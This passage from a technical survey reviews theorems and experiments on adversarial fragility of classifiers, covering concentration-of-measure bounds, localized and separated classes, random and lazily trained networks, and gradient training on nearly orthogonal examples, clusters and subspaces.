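A peak density of 5.3 billion is also less extreme than it sounds, because a class of 784-pixel images reaches it if each pixel stays within 97.2% of its range. If each pixel stays within half of its range, U is 2^784, or about 10^236, and the bound gives no information at any radius below 13.1. For comparison, the longest distance in the unit cube is 28. Shafahi and colleagues note that U is 1 only when pixels are independent and uniform, like television static, whereas neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues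 measured how little volume real image classes occupy and conclude that these classes depart from the assumptions behind such bounds.

If images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with random noise and attacking the noisy images. This makes U finite but not necessarily small. For example, a single 784-pixel image with uniform noise between -0.1 and 0.1 on each pixel has a density of 5^784, and the bound gives no guarantee for attacks of radius less than about 20.

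High dimension alone does not force fragility either, as Shafahi and colleagues prove. They enlarge MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of coordinates by b² and every ℓ2 distance between images, including the gap between classes, by b. A classifier for the small images can label the large ones after averaging each block, which shrinks any ℓ2 change by at least a factor of b. If the classifier is robust at ε on the small images, it is therefore robust at bε on the large ones. Conversely, any classifier robust at bε on the large images yields one robust at ε on the small images, so the best achievable robustness grows by exactly a factor of b.

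Separation also limits the error-region argument. If two equally likely classes lie 2r apart, each has probability 1/2, and expanding one by less than 2r reaches none of the other. So α(b) is 1/2 for every b below 2r, and at those distances the theorem covers only classifiers that are wrong more than half of the time.

The argument can still work within a single class, however. Suppose that one class is spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions and the other sits at its centre. The half-gap is 0.5, and a perfect, robust classifier exists. But if a classifier mislabels 1% of the points on the sphere, more than half of that class lies within 0.029 of a mislabelled point, and 99% within 0.058. This classifier is fragile at a small fraction of the half-gap, even though the data are unambiguous. Researchers have trained networks on a similar task with two concentric spheres.

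### Robustness and localized classes

People sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6, but small changes to an image rarely fool them. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take human vision as a reason to doubt that proofs from concentration of measure describe natural images. They conclude that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class in the distribution is localized.

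The data lie inside a ball of radius 1, at least 0.1 from its surface, and the ℓ2 attack radius ε is at most 0.1. If a classifier has robust error at most δ, then at least one class has probability at least 1 − δ on a set with volume at most C·exp(−dε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

Overall robust error is an average over the classes, so at least one class has robust error at most δ. Let A be the region where the classifier assigns that class's label, and let A′ be the part of A at least ε from its boundary. The class's robust inputs all lie in A′, so A′ has probability at least 1 − δ under that class's distribution.

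The remaining step bounds the volume of A′. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality concerns the set formed by adding every point of one set to every point of another. In d dimensions, the d-th root of its volume is at least the sum of the d-th roots of the two original volumes. Adding a ball of radius ε to A′ gives a set that still fits inside A. Therefore

Vol(A)^(1/d) ≥ Vol(A′)^(1/d) + ε·Vol(B)^(1/d),

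where B is the ball of radius 1. Since A lies inside B, replacing Vol(B) with Vol(A) keeps the inequality true. Rearranging gives Vol(A′) ≤ (1 − ε)^d·Vol(A), which is at most exp(−dε)·Vol(A). With d = 784 and ε = 0.05, A′ has at most about 3 × 10^−18 of the volume of A.

This restriction is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Assuming that data stay 0.1 from the surface already confines them to a ball with 0.9^d of the original volume, without any reference to a classifier. Localization therefore doesn't guarantee that a task has a robust classifier. Pal and colleagues make the related point that every class might occupy the same tiny set, in which case even an accurate classifier might not exist.

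The theorem can also be weak when classes are unbalanced. If 95% of images are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5% at every radius. The region A is then the whole ball, so the theorem barely restricts how the dogs are distributed and doesn't restrict the cats at all. With K equally likely classes, a robust error of δ restricts every class, because no class can have a robust error above Kδ.

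Pal and colleagues add a separation condition to prove the other direction. Suppose each class k has probability at least 1 − δ on a set S_k, and probability at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust error at most δ + γ. As with r-separated classes, the classifier labels each point by the nearest set. If an input lies in its own class's set and more than 2ε from the others, an attack of size ε cannot move it closer to another class's set than to its own.

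Localization and separation together are therefore enough for robustness, but the proof uses only the distances between the sets, not their volumes. The condition is a version of r-separation that allows exceptions, and the small volume results from robustness rather than causing it.

An example on the unit sphere shows how such data avoid the earlier bounds. For a sphere in d dimensions, Shafahi and colleagues prove that a random input from a class whose label covers at most half of the sphere is misclassified or attackable with probability at least

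1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the peak density relative to the uniform distribution and ε is measured along the surface. With V = 2, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, this is more than 99.999%.

Pal and colleagues put class 1 in a cap within 0.1 of a chosen pole, with the distance from the pole uniform between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 grows without limit towards the pole, so V is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

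A flat cut along the edge of the cap classifies everything correctly. An attack of size 0.05 along the surface can push half of class 1 across the cut but, in high dimensions, almost none of class 2. The robust error is therefore about 25% if the classes are equally likely, and for smaller attacks it falls in proportion to their size ε.

The classes in this example touch at the edge of the cap, so the gap between them is zero. Removing class 2 from the ring between 0.1 and 0.2 separates them and discards less than 10^−69 of the sphere in 100 dimensions. A cut at 0.15 then has zero robust error at every radius below 0.05. Almost any gap can be created here by discarding very little of the sphere, because the cap and the ring around it hold so little of it.

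### Two half-balls

Even when a gap separates two classes, almost all of each class can lie close to it. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) cut a ball of radius 1 in half and separate the halves so that their flat faces are 2r apart. Each half is one class, with its inputs spread evenly inside. The classifier's decision boundary is the plane midway between the faces. The classifier makes no errors, and no attack smaller than r can fool it.

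In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a half-ball lies close to its flat face. The distance of a random point from the face is of order 1/√d, because the squares of its d coordinates must share a total of at most 1. A typical input is therefore only slightly farther from the plane than the closest one. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for ε between r and 1 + r, an attack of size ε succeeds on a random input with probability at least

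1 − (1 − (ε − r)²)^(d/2).

When r = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, no attack succeeds at any ε below 0.1. At ε = 0.15, attacks succeed on at least 97.9% of inputs, and at ε = 0.2, they succeed on all but about two in ten million.

Random changes, by contrast, rarely flip the label in high dimensions. Sutton and colleagues draw a change uniformly from the ball of radius ε and show that the chance of a flip is below (1 − (r/ε)²)^(d/2). With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, this is less than 10^−191. Only movement straight towards the plane helps to flip the label, and a random change of length 0.2 is spread over 3,072 directions. It typically moves the input about 0.004 towards or away from the plane, far short of the 0.1 needed. The MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues showed the same contrast between adversarial and random changes.

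The contrast depends on a gap and on the length of the noise. Without a gap (r = 0), typical distances to the plane shrink in proportion to 1/√d, as does the component of a random change perpendicular to the plane. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of a random flip in this case does not fall to zero as d grows. For changes of length 0.2, it approaches about 6%. Random noise can also flip inputs despite a gap if its length grows with d. Independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 in every coordinate has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5 in 3,072 dimensions, and it flips roughly one input in eight when r = 0.1.

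The attacks on the half-balls begin to succeed only beyond the half-gap, so they are consistent with the existence of a classifier that is robust up to r. Beyond the half-gap, no other classifier could do much better. Each input has a mirror image in the opposite class, and at ε = 0.15 at least 97.9% of these pairs lie within 2ε of each other. Every classifier fails on at least one input in each such pair, so its robust error is at least 48.9%.

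As with the two segments, moving the boundary to within 0.01 of one class makes the classifier fragile to changes smaller than half the gap. With r = 0.1 and d = 3,072 again, attacks of size 0.07 then succeed on at least 99.6% of that class. Random changes drawn from the ball of radius 0.07 flip fewer than one input in ten trillion, so tests with random noise would almost certainly miss the problem.

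## Proofs about gradient training on nearly orthogonal examples

Separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Gradient training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network fits its training examples. Networks with random weights are already fragile, whatever the data. It is harder to prove anything about networks after long training. Vardi and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer ends up fragile if its training examples lie nearly at right angles to one another.

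### Networks with random weights

Suppose f(x) = w·x, where the d weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Suppose also that x has length √d, as it does when every coordinate is 1 or −1. Then f(x) is a normal variable with standard deviation 1, and w has length close to 1. The distance from x to the decision boundary, |f(x)|/‖w‖, is therefore around 1. With d = 10,000, that is 1% of the length of x.

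Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks with several layers. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The number of layers is fixed, and each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any nonzero input x of dimension d and most choices of random weights, some change to x of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, flips the sign of the output.

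The proof compares the output with its gradient, which points in the direction of fastest increase and whose length is the rate of increase. If x has length √d, the absolute value of the output is very likely at most √(log d). The gradient's length stays above a positive constant everywhere near x. Moving x along or against the gradient by a distance proportional to √(log d) is therefore enough to change the output's sign.

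Since x can be any input, the result holds for most inputs from any distribution, including one whose classes are far apart. Daniely and Schacham point out that the fragility here comes from the network, unlike in the proofs from concentration of measure, so it remains even when some other classifier would be robust.

Later work removed most of the conditions on width. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example in networks with one hidden layer, even if that layer is not narrower than the input. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this to deeper networks in which no layer is exponentially wider than another. It also showed that these networks are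 very close to linear near a given input, which is why the linear example is a good guide. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the remaining width condition and allowed activation functions other than ReLU.

Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) applies concentration of measure to rotations instead of to the data. Rotating the random first-layer weights leaves their distribution unchanged, so a random network at a fixed input behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated input. If every neuron's function is odd, meaning that σ(−t) = −σ(t), the output is positive for as many rotations as it is negative. By concentration of measure, nearly every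 rotation is then close to one that gives the opposite label.

The distance in this proof shrinks as the number of values at each position grows, so the bound is uninformative for a photograph with three colour values per pixel. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* improves the distance to order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the total number of input coordinates, and finds the adversarial change with one gradient step. It still assumes many values at each position, and it requires smooth alternatives to ReLU. No proof could improve the order of this distance, because a random linear function already needs a change of about ‖x‖/√d.

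### Networks that stay near their random start

Very wide networks can fit their training examples while the weights of each neuron barely move, a regime called lazy training. Theorists often study it because the network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which lets them prove that training succeeds and that the trained network is accurate on new inputs. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proved that these networks are as fragile as networks with random weights.

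One proof covers networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and d-dimensional inputs of norm 1. Each neuron's weights start as independent standard normals, and the proof assumes that training moves each neuron's weight vector by at most C/√m, where C is a constant. This movement changes the output by at most a constant, while the gradient with respect to the input still has norm of order √d. A single gradient step of length of order 1/√d therefore flips the label, as it does at random initialization.

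The theorem covers all the networks in this neighbourhood at once, so it applies to any training method that keeps the weights this close to their initial values, including adversarial training. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, the robust error is at least 90% with high probability, at a perturbation radius of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors.

The proof requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, no width satisfies both limits until d reaches about 3 million, far above the input dimension of most image classifiers. The evidence at ordinary sizes therefore comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, stopping training if a network left the lazy neighbourhood. Every network had a test error below 1%. They shrank the images to vary d between 25 and 784, and the shortest gradient step that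 flipped a predicted label fell roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

They also tried adversarial training, moving the weights back into the neighbourhood after each step. With 1,000 neurons, robust accuracy dropped sharply at a radius of about 5/√d, which is 18% of the input's length when d is 784. But when they let the weight vectors move further, by slightly more than 25/√m, the networks completely resisted the attacks at a radius of 0.2.

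Long training can move a network's weights far from their start, to values that depend on the data, so a proof about random or lazy networks can't explain why a fully trained network is fragile. Daniely and Schacham found small perturbations that fool trained networks with two to eight layers. The networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Each image was scaled to length 28, and a change of a few units flipped the label of most of the 1,000 images the researchers attacked. Their theorem doesn't cover these trained weights, so explaining why training produces fragile networks requires a different argument.

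### One neuron for each example

Vardi and colleagues analyse a training set of n examples, each of length √d and labelled +1 or −1. The inner product of two examples is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, which here equals d times the cosine of the angle between them. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different examples. If p is much smaller than d, the examples are nearly orthogonal and every pair lies about √(2d) apart.

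With d = 10,000, the examples have length 100 and lie about 141 apart, so the half-gap of the training set is about 71.

The network has one hidden layer and computes

N(x) = Σ v_j · max(0, w_j·x + b_j),

where neuron j has the input weights w_j, the bias b_j and the output weight v_j. The sign of N(x) gives the label. To build a robust network, suppose that p is at most a·d for some a below 1, and assign one neuron to each example:

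w_j = 2x_j / ((1 − a)d), b_j = −(1 + a)/(1 − a), v_j = y_j.

Each neuron's value before the ReLU is 1 on its own example and at most −1 on every other example. So only the matching neuron is active on each example, and it gives the right label.

Each neuron's weight vector has length 2/((1 − a)√d), so a change to the input shorter than (1 − a)√d/2 alters the neuron's value by less than 1. The matching neuron stays active, all the others stay off, and the label does not change. Vardi and colleagues state their theorem for half this radius, at which the matching neuron's output is still at least 1/2. For orthogonal examples a is 0, so with d = 10,000 no change shorter than 50 alters the label.

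Near-orthogonality is a mild requirement here, because the construction requires only that no two examples point in almost the same direction. For large enough d, random points on a sphere satisfy this with a = 1/2 with high probability, even if n is as large as d³.

### What gradient training approaches

The training theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The loss is the sum of exp(−y·N(x)) over the examples, or the logistic loss, which behaves similarly when an example is classified correctly by a wide margin. Once all the examples are classified correctly, enlarging the weights reduces the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. Multiplying every parameter by α multiplies the output by α², which doesn't change the predicted labels, so robustness depends only on the direction of the parameter vector.

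Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had already determined which directions are possible. Write θ for the vector of all weights and biases. If gradient flow reaches a low enough loss to classify every training example correctly, the direction of θ converges to that of a KKT point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to y_i·N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i.

This is the maximum-margin problem in parameter space. Its solution is the parameter vector with the smallest norm that gives every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side, which maximizes the parameter-space margin. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, and the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this rule to problems with constraints. A KKT point satisfies these conditions but may not be even a local minimum.

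For this network, the conditions require numbers λ_i ≥ 0 such that

w_j = v_j · Σ λ_i y_i s_ij x_i and b_j = v_j · Σ λ_i y_i s_ij.

Here s_ij is 1 if neuron j is active on example i, 0 if it is inactive, and can be any value from 0 to 1 if the neuron is exactly at its threshold. If the network's output on example i has the correct sign and magnitude greater than 1, then λ_i = 0, so the example has no influence on the weights.

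The conditions imply that the input weights of each neuron with a positive output weight are a sum of training examples, with plus signs on the positive examples and minus signs on the negative ones. The signs are reversed for neurons with a negative output weight. The proof uses no other property of the trained network.

### Why a larger margin can make a network fragile

An example from Vardi and colleagues shows why the parameter-space margin can favour fragile networks. The data are d orthogonal examples of length √d, half of them positive. The robust network has one neuron per example x_j, with weights 2x_j/d and bias −1. A second network halves the weights and sets every bias to 0, and it still outputs exactly 1 on each positive example and −1 on each negative one.

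In the second network, however, each example lies exactly at the threshold of all the neurons that belong to other examples, so any step towards those examples switches their neurons on. When d = 10,000, adding 4/d times the sum of the 5,000 negative examples to a positive example is a change of length 2.83. It raises the value of each negative neuron by only 0.0004, but the 5,000 increases add up to 2, which takes the output from 1 to −1. The robust network withstands changes more than 17 times as long, because its biases keep the other neurons switched off.

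However, the biases reduce the parameter-space margin, as they did for the single neuron discussed earlier. Multiplying a neuron's output weight by some factor and dividing its other parameters by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, so each neuron can be rescaled to make its parameters as small as possible. When both networks are rescaled this way, the fragile network's parameter-space margin is about 100 times that of the robust one.

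### One vector that flips every training example

The second network is only an illustration, but the theorem applies to every KKT point. Let c be the smaller class's share of the examples, and suppose that

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Let u = Σ y_i x_i be the sum of the examples weighted by their labels. Vardi and colleagues prove that some multiple z of u can flip the classification of every example. Subtracting z from any positive example gives an output of −1 or less, and adding z to any negative example gives an output of 1 or more. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²n)).

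For a positive example, the proof tracks the output as the input moves by −z. The limit on n forces every example to lie exactly on the margin, with an output of 1 or −1, so the output for a positive example starts at 1 and has to fall by 2 to reach −1.

Neurons with positive output weights cannot prevent this. Their input weights are sums of label-weighted examples, and each term in the sum has an inner product with u of at least d − np, because the example itself contributes d and the other examples cancel at most np. Since np is well below d, these inner products are positive, so moving against u lowers the value of every such neuron or leaves it unchanged.

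The same calculation with reversed signs shows that moving against u raises the values of neurons with negative output weights. An inactive neuron has no effect on the output until its value passes 0, so the proof divides the move into two parts. The KKT conditions imply that an inactive neuron cannot be far below 0 when p is small. The first part of the move, η₁u with η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − np), brings every neuron with a negative output weight to 0 or above. The second part raises these neurons' values further, which lowers the output.

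The proof then shows that the combined effect of these neurons can't be negligible. Together they must contribute −1 or lower to the output on each negative example, and because the examples are nearly orthogonal, most of this must come from the example's own term in their weights. At least cn examples are negative, and for each one the coefficients of that term must sum to about 1/d over the neurons. Moving by ηu changes the output by about ηd times the sum of these coefficients over all negative examples, or roughly ηcn. Lowering the output by 2 therefore requires η of about 2/(cn). Since u has length about √(nd), the change has length about 2√(d/n)/c, which gives the rate in the theorem.

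The vector u is effective because it overlaps slightly with every example. For orthogonal examples, the cosine of the angle between u and each label-weighted example is 1/√n, so the angle is 89 degrees when n = 3,333. A step along u barely changes the input's similarity to any single example, but the network adds up thousands of these changes.

### The theorem in numbers

Take d = 10,000 and n = 3,333 orthogonal examples, divided as evenly as possible between the classes. Here p is 0 and c is about 0.5, and n is the largest value that the theorem allows. The proof uses

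η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − np) and η₂ = 2(ck + 1)(d + 1)/(nc(d − np)),

where k = n(p + 1)/(d + 1), which is about 1/3. This gives η₁ = 0.0001 and η₂ ≈ 0.0014. The vector u has length √(nd), about 5,773, so z has length 0.0015 × 5,773, or about 8.7.

| Distance, for examples of length 100 | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| Half-gap of the training set | 71 |
| Radius that the constructed network withstands | 50 |
| Change that takes every output at a KKT point past the opposite margin | 8.7 |
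| Change that brings every output at a KKT point to 0 or past it | 4.6 |
| Input-space margin of the best linear classifier | 1.7 |

Reducing the output to 0 needs only half of η₂, so it takes a change of 4.6. The best linear classifier has a margin of √(d/n), half the distance between the two class averages. The theorem gives only an upper limit for the trained network, but that limit is much closer to the linear classifier's margin than to the constructed network's.

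These figures use the constants from inside the proof. The simpler bound that Vardi and colleagues use to derive the final rate is 18√(2d)/(c√n), which would give 88, more than the half-gap. Unequal class sizes also weaken the result. If only 10% of the examples belong to one class, z grows from 8.7 to about 36, because the proof guarantees less combined effect from the neurons that support the smaller class.

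### The same change for every example and network

The vector u depends only on the training examples and their labels. The inner-product argument doesn't depend on the number of neurons, the random initialization or the particular KKT point, so the same z works for every network that gradient flow might converge to on that dataset. The argument also uses nothing specific to the attacked example except its label, which determines the sign of z.

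Vardi and colleagues connect this to two earlier experimental findings. A single perturbation can often change the labels of many images, and a perturbation made for one network often fools others trained separately. The theorem shows that training causes both effects in a simple case, but it does not establish that they have the same cause in deep image classifiers, whose training data are far from orthogonal.

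### Limits on the data and the training

The robust construction requires only enough near-orthogonality to keep neurons from responding to one another's examples. The fragility proof requires much stronger near-orthogonality, because an example's small inner products with all the others could add up and cancel its own contribution to u. This is why n can be at most about d/(3p) when p is large.

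This limit is severe for random inputs. Two random points of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions have an inner product with a standard deviation of 100. Among a dozen such points, the largest inner product between any two is typically around 250, which limits n to 13. With 12 examples split evenly, the proof's constants give a perturbation about 200 long, twice the length of the inputs, so the guarantee is useful only in higher dimensions. For n of order √d/log d random examples, the perturbation grows roughly as d^(1/4) while the inputs' length grows as √d, so the ratio of perturbation to input length gradually falls towards zero.

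An extension requires only that the examples exactly on the margin have length √d, be nearly orthogonal and meet the limit on n. Examples with outputs beyond 1 have λ_i = 0 and don't enter the formulas for the weights, so the proof can ignore them. The full dataset may therefore be arbitrarily large and may contain clusters or inputs of different lengths.

This extension guarantees perturbations only for the examples on the margin, and the perturbation gets longer when there are fewer of them. With 100 orthogonal examples on the margin, half from each class, and d = 10,000, the constants give a length of about 40 instead of 8.7. The condition is also hard to check before training, because the trained network determines which examples end up on the margin.

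The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer in the limit of very long training. If training stops at an ordinary loss, the weights could still be far from a KKT point. The theorem also does not cover test inputs, although Vardi and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve on training examples than on test inputs. Later proofs cover test inputs and clustered data.

### Larger datasets and wider networks

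Vardi and colleagues tested whether the limit on n reflects a real change in behaviour or only the method of proof. They drew random inputs of length √d, with the dimension d ranging from 100 to 1,000, and labelled each one at random. The number of examples ranged from √d to d^1.5, so the largest dataset had about 31,600 examples in 1,000 dimensions. To get close to a KKT point, they trained until the loss was below 10^−30, using a learning rate that grew by 10% every 100 steps.

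No finite training run puts examples exactly on the margin, so Vardi and colleagues counted those with outputs up to 10% above the smallest. They added up these examples, weighted by their labels, and measured how far the examples had to move along the resulting direction for the network to change its classification of all of them. For every size of dataset, this distance was much smaller than √d. With n = √d, all the examples were on the margin, and with larger n at least 92% were, so a single small perturbation flipped almost the whole training set. The extension to datasets with few examples on the margin doesn't explain this result, since most of these datasets had far more examples there than it allows. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that the limit on n can be relaxed considerably.

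The experiments are limited evidence about separated classes because their labels are random. Any input on the sphere can have either label, so only the finite training set has a gap. The networks also had 1,000 neurons, fewer than the number of examples in the largest datasets, so for those datasets the construction with one neuron per example does not show that the networks could have been robust.

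Another experiment avoids this problem with the number of neurons. It used as many training examples as dimensions, at most 1,000, and varied the width of the hidden layer from 100 to 8,000 neurons. The distance needed to flip the examples on the margin hardly changed with width. The widest networks had at least eight neurons per training example, more than the robust construction needs, but they were still fragile after training.

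## Proofs about gradient training on clusters and subspaces

The fragility theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers only the training examples, which are isolated and nearly orthogonal to one another. A new random input would be nearly orthogonal to all of them, so the training set would not help predict its label. If inputs instead come in clusters and each cluster has one label, a new input resembles the training examples from its own cluster. A trained network can then be accurate on new inputs, and a proof can address whether it is also robust on them.

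### Clusters with nearly orthogonal centres

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, study k equally likely clusters in d dimensions. Each input is the centre of its cluster, a vector of length √d, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where σ is at most 1. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two centres, they require

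k·(p + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10.

This condition jointly limits the number of clusters, their spread and the overlap between their centres. With high probability, the inner product of two inputs from different clusters is at most p + 4σ√d·ln d, and for two inputs from the same cluster it is at least d − 4σ√d·ln d. The extra 1 on each side comes from the network's biases. An input's overlaps with all the other clusters therefore add up to less than a tenth of its overlap with its own cluster.

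Because the noise is Gaussian, the gap between the classes is technically zero, but the classes are separated except with very small probability. Frei and colleagues assume well-separated clusters so that a robust classifier exists and any fragility comes from the training method.

The robust network adapts the earlier construction by using one neuron per cluster instead of one per example. For a cluster with centre μ and label y, the neuron has input weights 4μ/d, bias −2 and output weight y. Its value before the ReLU is about 2 on inputs from its own cluster and about −2 on all others. For large d, nearly every input keeps its label under any change of length up to √d/8. No classifier could tolerate changes of a larger order than √d, because the distance between clusters is also of order √d.

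Gradient flow finds a different network, converging in direction to a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, as in the nearly orthogonal case. Frei and colleagues prove that every KKT point is almost perfectly accurate on new inputs if there are at least k(ln d)² training examples, which is enough to include every cluster. The number of examples may far exceed d, which the earlier theorem did not allow. But it cannot be exponential in d, because noise would then place some examples near the centre of a cluster with the other label.

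Every KKT point is also fragile if there are many clusters. Here u is a label-weighted sum of the cluster centres, and c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. Subtracting some multiple of u from positive inputs and adding it to negative ones flips the label of nearly every new input. The length of this multiple is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where k is the number of clusters. The distance to the boundary therefore shrinks as k grows, even though the centres stay equally far apart. As with nearly orthogonal examples, this happens because a step along u overlaps only slightly with each centre, but the trained network adds up all k overlaps.

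### A case with 1,600 clusters

Suppose d = 1,000,000, σ = 0.001, and there are 1,600 clusters with exactly orthogonal centres, half of them positive. The left side of the condition is then about 90,000 and the right side about 99,995, so the theorem applies in principle. Each centre has length 1,000 and is 1,414 from every other centre, while a typical input is only about 1 from its own centre.

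The constructed network withstands changes of almost 500 on nearly every input, because its active neuron has a value of about 2 and weights of length 0.004. The theorem does not specify the constant for the trained network. But if σ shrinks to zero, each cluster becomes a single point, and the constants in the proof by Vardi and colleagues apply. With those constants, a change of about 50 is enough to bring every output to zero or past it.

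With only 16 clusters, the same calculation gives a perturbation of length 500, which is no shorter than those the constructed network can withstand, so the theorem shows fragility only when there are many clusters.

The training set contains enough information for a much more robust classifier. The guarantee on new inputs needs about 305,000 examples here, enough that several lie close to every centre. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on them would withstand changes of about 700 on nearly every input. Frei and colleagues make the same comparison to show that trained networks, however many parameters they have, behave differently from nearest-neighbour classifiers.

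The clusters in this example are very tight. With σ = 1, even 100 orthogonal clusters would need about 8.4 billion dimensions to satisfy the condition. Even two clusters would fail it at the 150,528 dimensions of an ordinary colour photograph.

The condition also lets a linear classifier solve the task, since the sign of u·x gives the correct label on nearly every input. Frei and colleagues conjecture that fragility persists with many more clusters, when no linear classifier is accurate.

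### One averaged direction for each class

The KKT conditions limit where training can end but do not give the final network explicitly. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured its form for ReLU networks that start with small weights and train on clusters with orthogonal centres. Up to a positive factor, the network would compute

f(x) = max(0, s₊·x) − max(0, s₋·x),

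where s₊ is the sum of the positive centres and s₋ the sum of the negative ones. Each neuron would then point along the average of a whole class instead of along a single cluster.

This network is accurate but fragile. On a positive centre, the first term is d and the second is 0. Subtracting ηu from the input lowers the first term and raises the second, which changes the output to d(1 − ηk). The output reaches 0 at η = 1/k. Because u has length √(kd), this change to the input has length √(d/k). In the example with 1,600 clusters, that is 25, the same as for the linear classifier u·x, so the ReLU neurons add no robustness.

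*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture in which training changes only the first layer. It assumes that the classes have similar numbers of clusters, the centres are exactly orthogonal, and σ = 1. The proof applies to ordinary gradient descent from small random weights, so it does not rely on infinitely long training.

After the first gradient step from such a small initialization, every neuron whose output weight is positive is active on every positive training example. A ReLU has slope 1 wherever it is active, so how much an example changes the neuron's weights depends mainly on how badly the network fits that example. The proof shows that the network fits all the examples about equally well throughout training. Each cluster also has about the same number of examples, so all the cluster centres in a class contribute almost equally to the weights.

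Averaging appears after on the order of 1/η steps, where η is now the learning rate, and the guarantee lasts for about exp(√k) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The trained network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly. If the classes have the same number of clusters, its robust error is nearly 100% at a radius of 4√(d/k). Early stopping within this period would not prevent the fragility.

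The theorem requires d to be at least of order k^10 and n at least of order k^7. For ten clusters, this is about ten billion dimensions, ignoring constants. Li, Pan and colleagues also simulated ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 100 training steps. Averaging still occurred, so it evidently doesn't require conditions as strong as the theorem's.

They also found averaging with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a network to distinguish one group of five classes from the other five. The network's inputs were vectors from CLIP, a pretrained image model that gives similar vectors to images of the same class. The experiment is therefore evidence for averaging on realistic clusters, but not on raw images.

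### Labels for individual clusters

If averaging causes the fragility, labels that distinguish the clusters might prevent it. Li, Pan and colleagues tested this by training a network to predict which of the k clusters an input belongs to. To get the original two-class label, they added the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracted those of the negative ones.

Under the same assumptions about the data, they prove that each neuron aligns with a single centre after enough steps of gradient descent. The resulting two-class classifier is nearly perfect even under attacks of order √d, which is the best possible order. The training inputs are unchanged and include no adversarial examples.

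The finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues construct another network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but remains fragile. Its weights for each cluster are that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. On a positive centre, the correct output is 2d, the other positive outputs are d and the negative ones are 0. Yet a change of about 2√(d/k) along u makes a negative output as large as the correct one. Robustness therefore also depends on gradient descent producing the network with separate directions.

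The theorem changes both the labels and the network. Each cluster's output has its own hidden neurons, whereas in the two-class network all the clusters in a class share neurons. The theorem therefore does not show how much of the improvement comes from the labels alone.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

The perturbations of clustered data above run along the class centres. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that networks can also be fragile in directions where the data do not vary, such as the brightness of a pixel that is black in every training image.

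Suppose all inputs lie in a linear subspace, with s directions perpendicular to it. A gradient step changes a neuron's input weights by adding multiples of training examples, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. This part has no effect on inputs in the subspace, so it causes no training error, but it affects the output when an adversary moves an input off the subspace.

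The theorem covers networks with m ReLU neurons and no biases. The initial weights are normal with variance 1/d, the output weights are fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and training changes only the first layer. If a of the m neurons are active on an input in the subspace, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient at that input has length at least √(as/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − exp(−s/16). When half the neurons are active and 90% of the directions are perpendicular to the data, this lower bound on the length is about 0.47.

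Training almost stops once the smallest correct output reaches about (ln d)². For the examples with the smallest outputs, a gradient of this size suggests that a change on the order of (ln d)² would flip the label. In high dimension, this is much smaller than the input length, √d.

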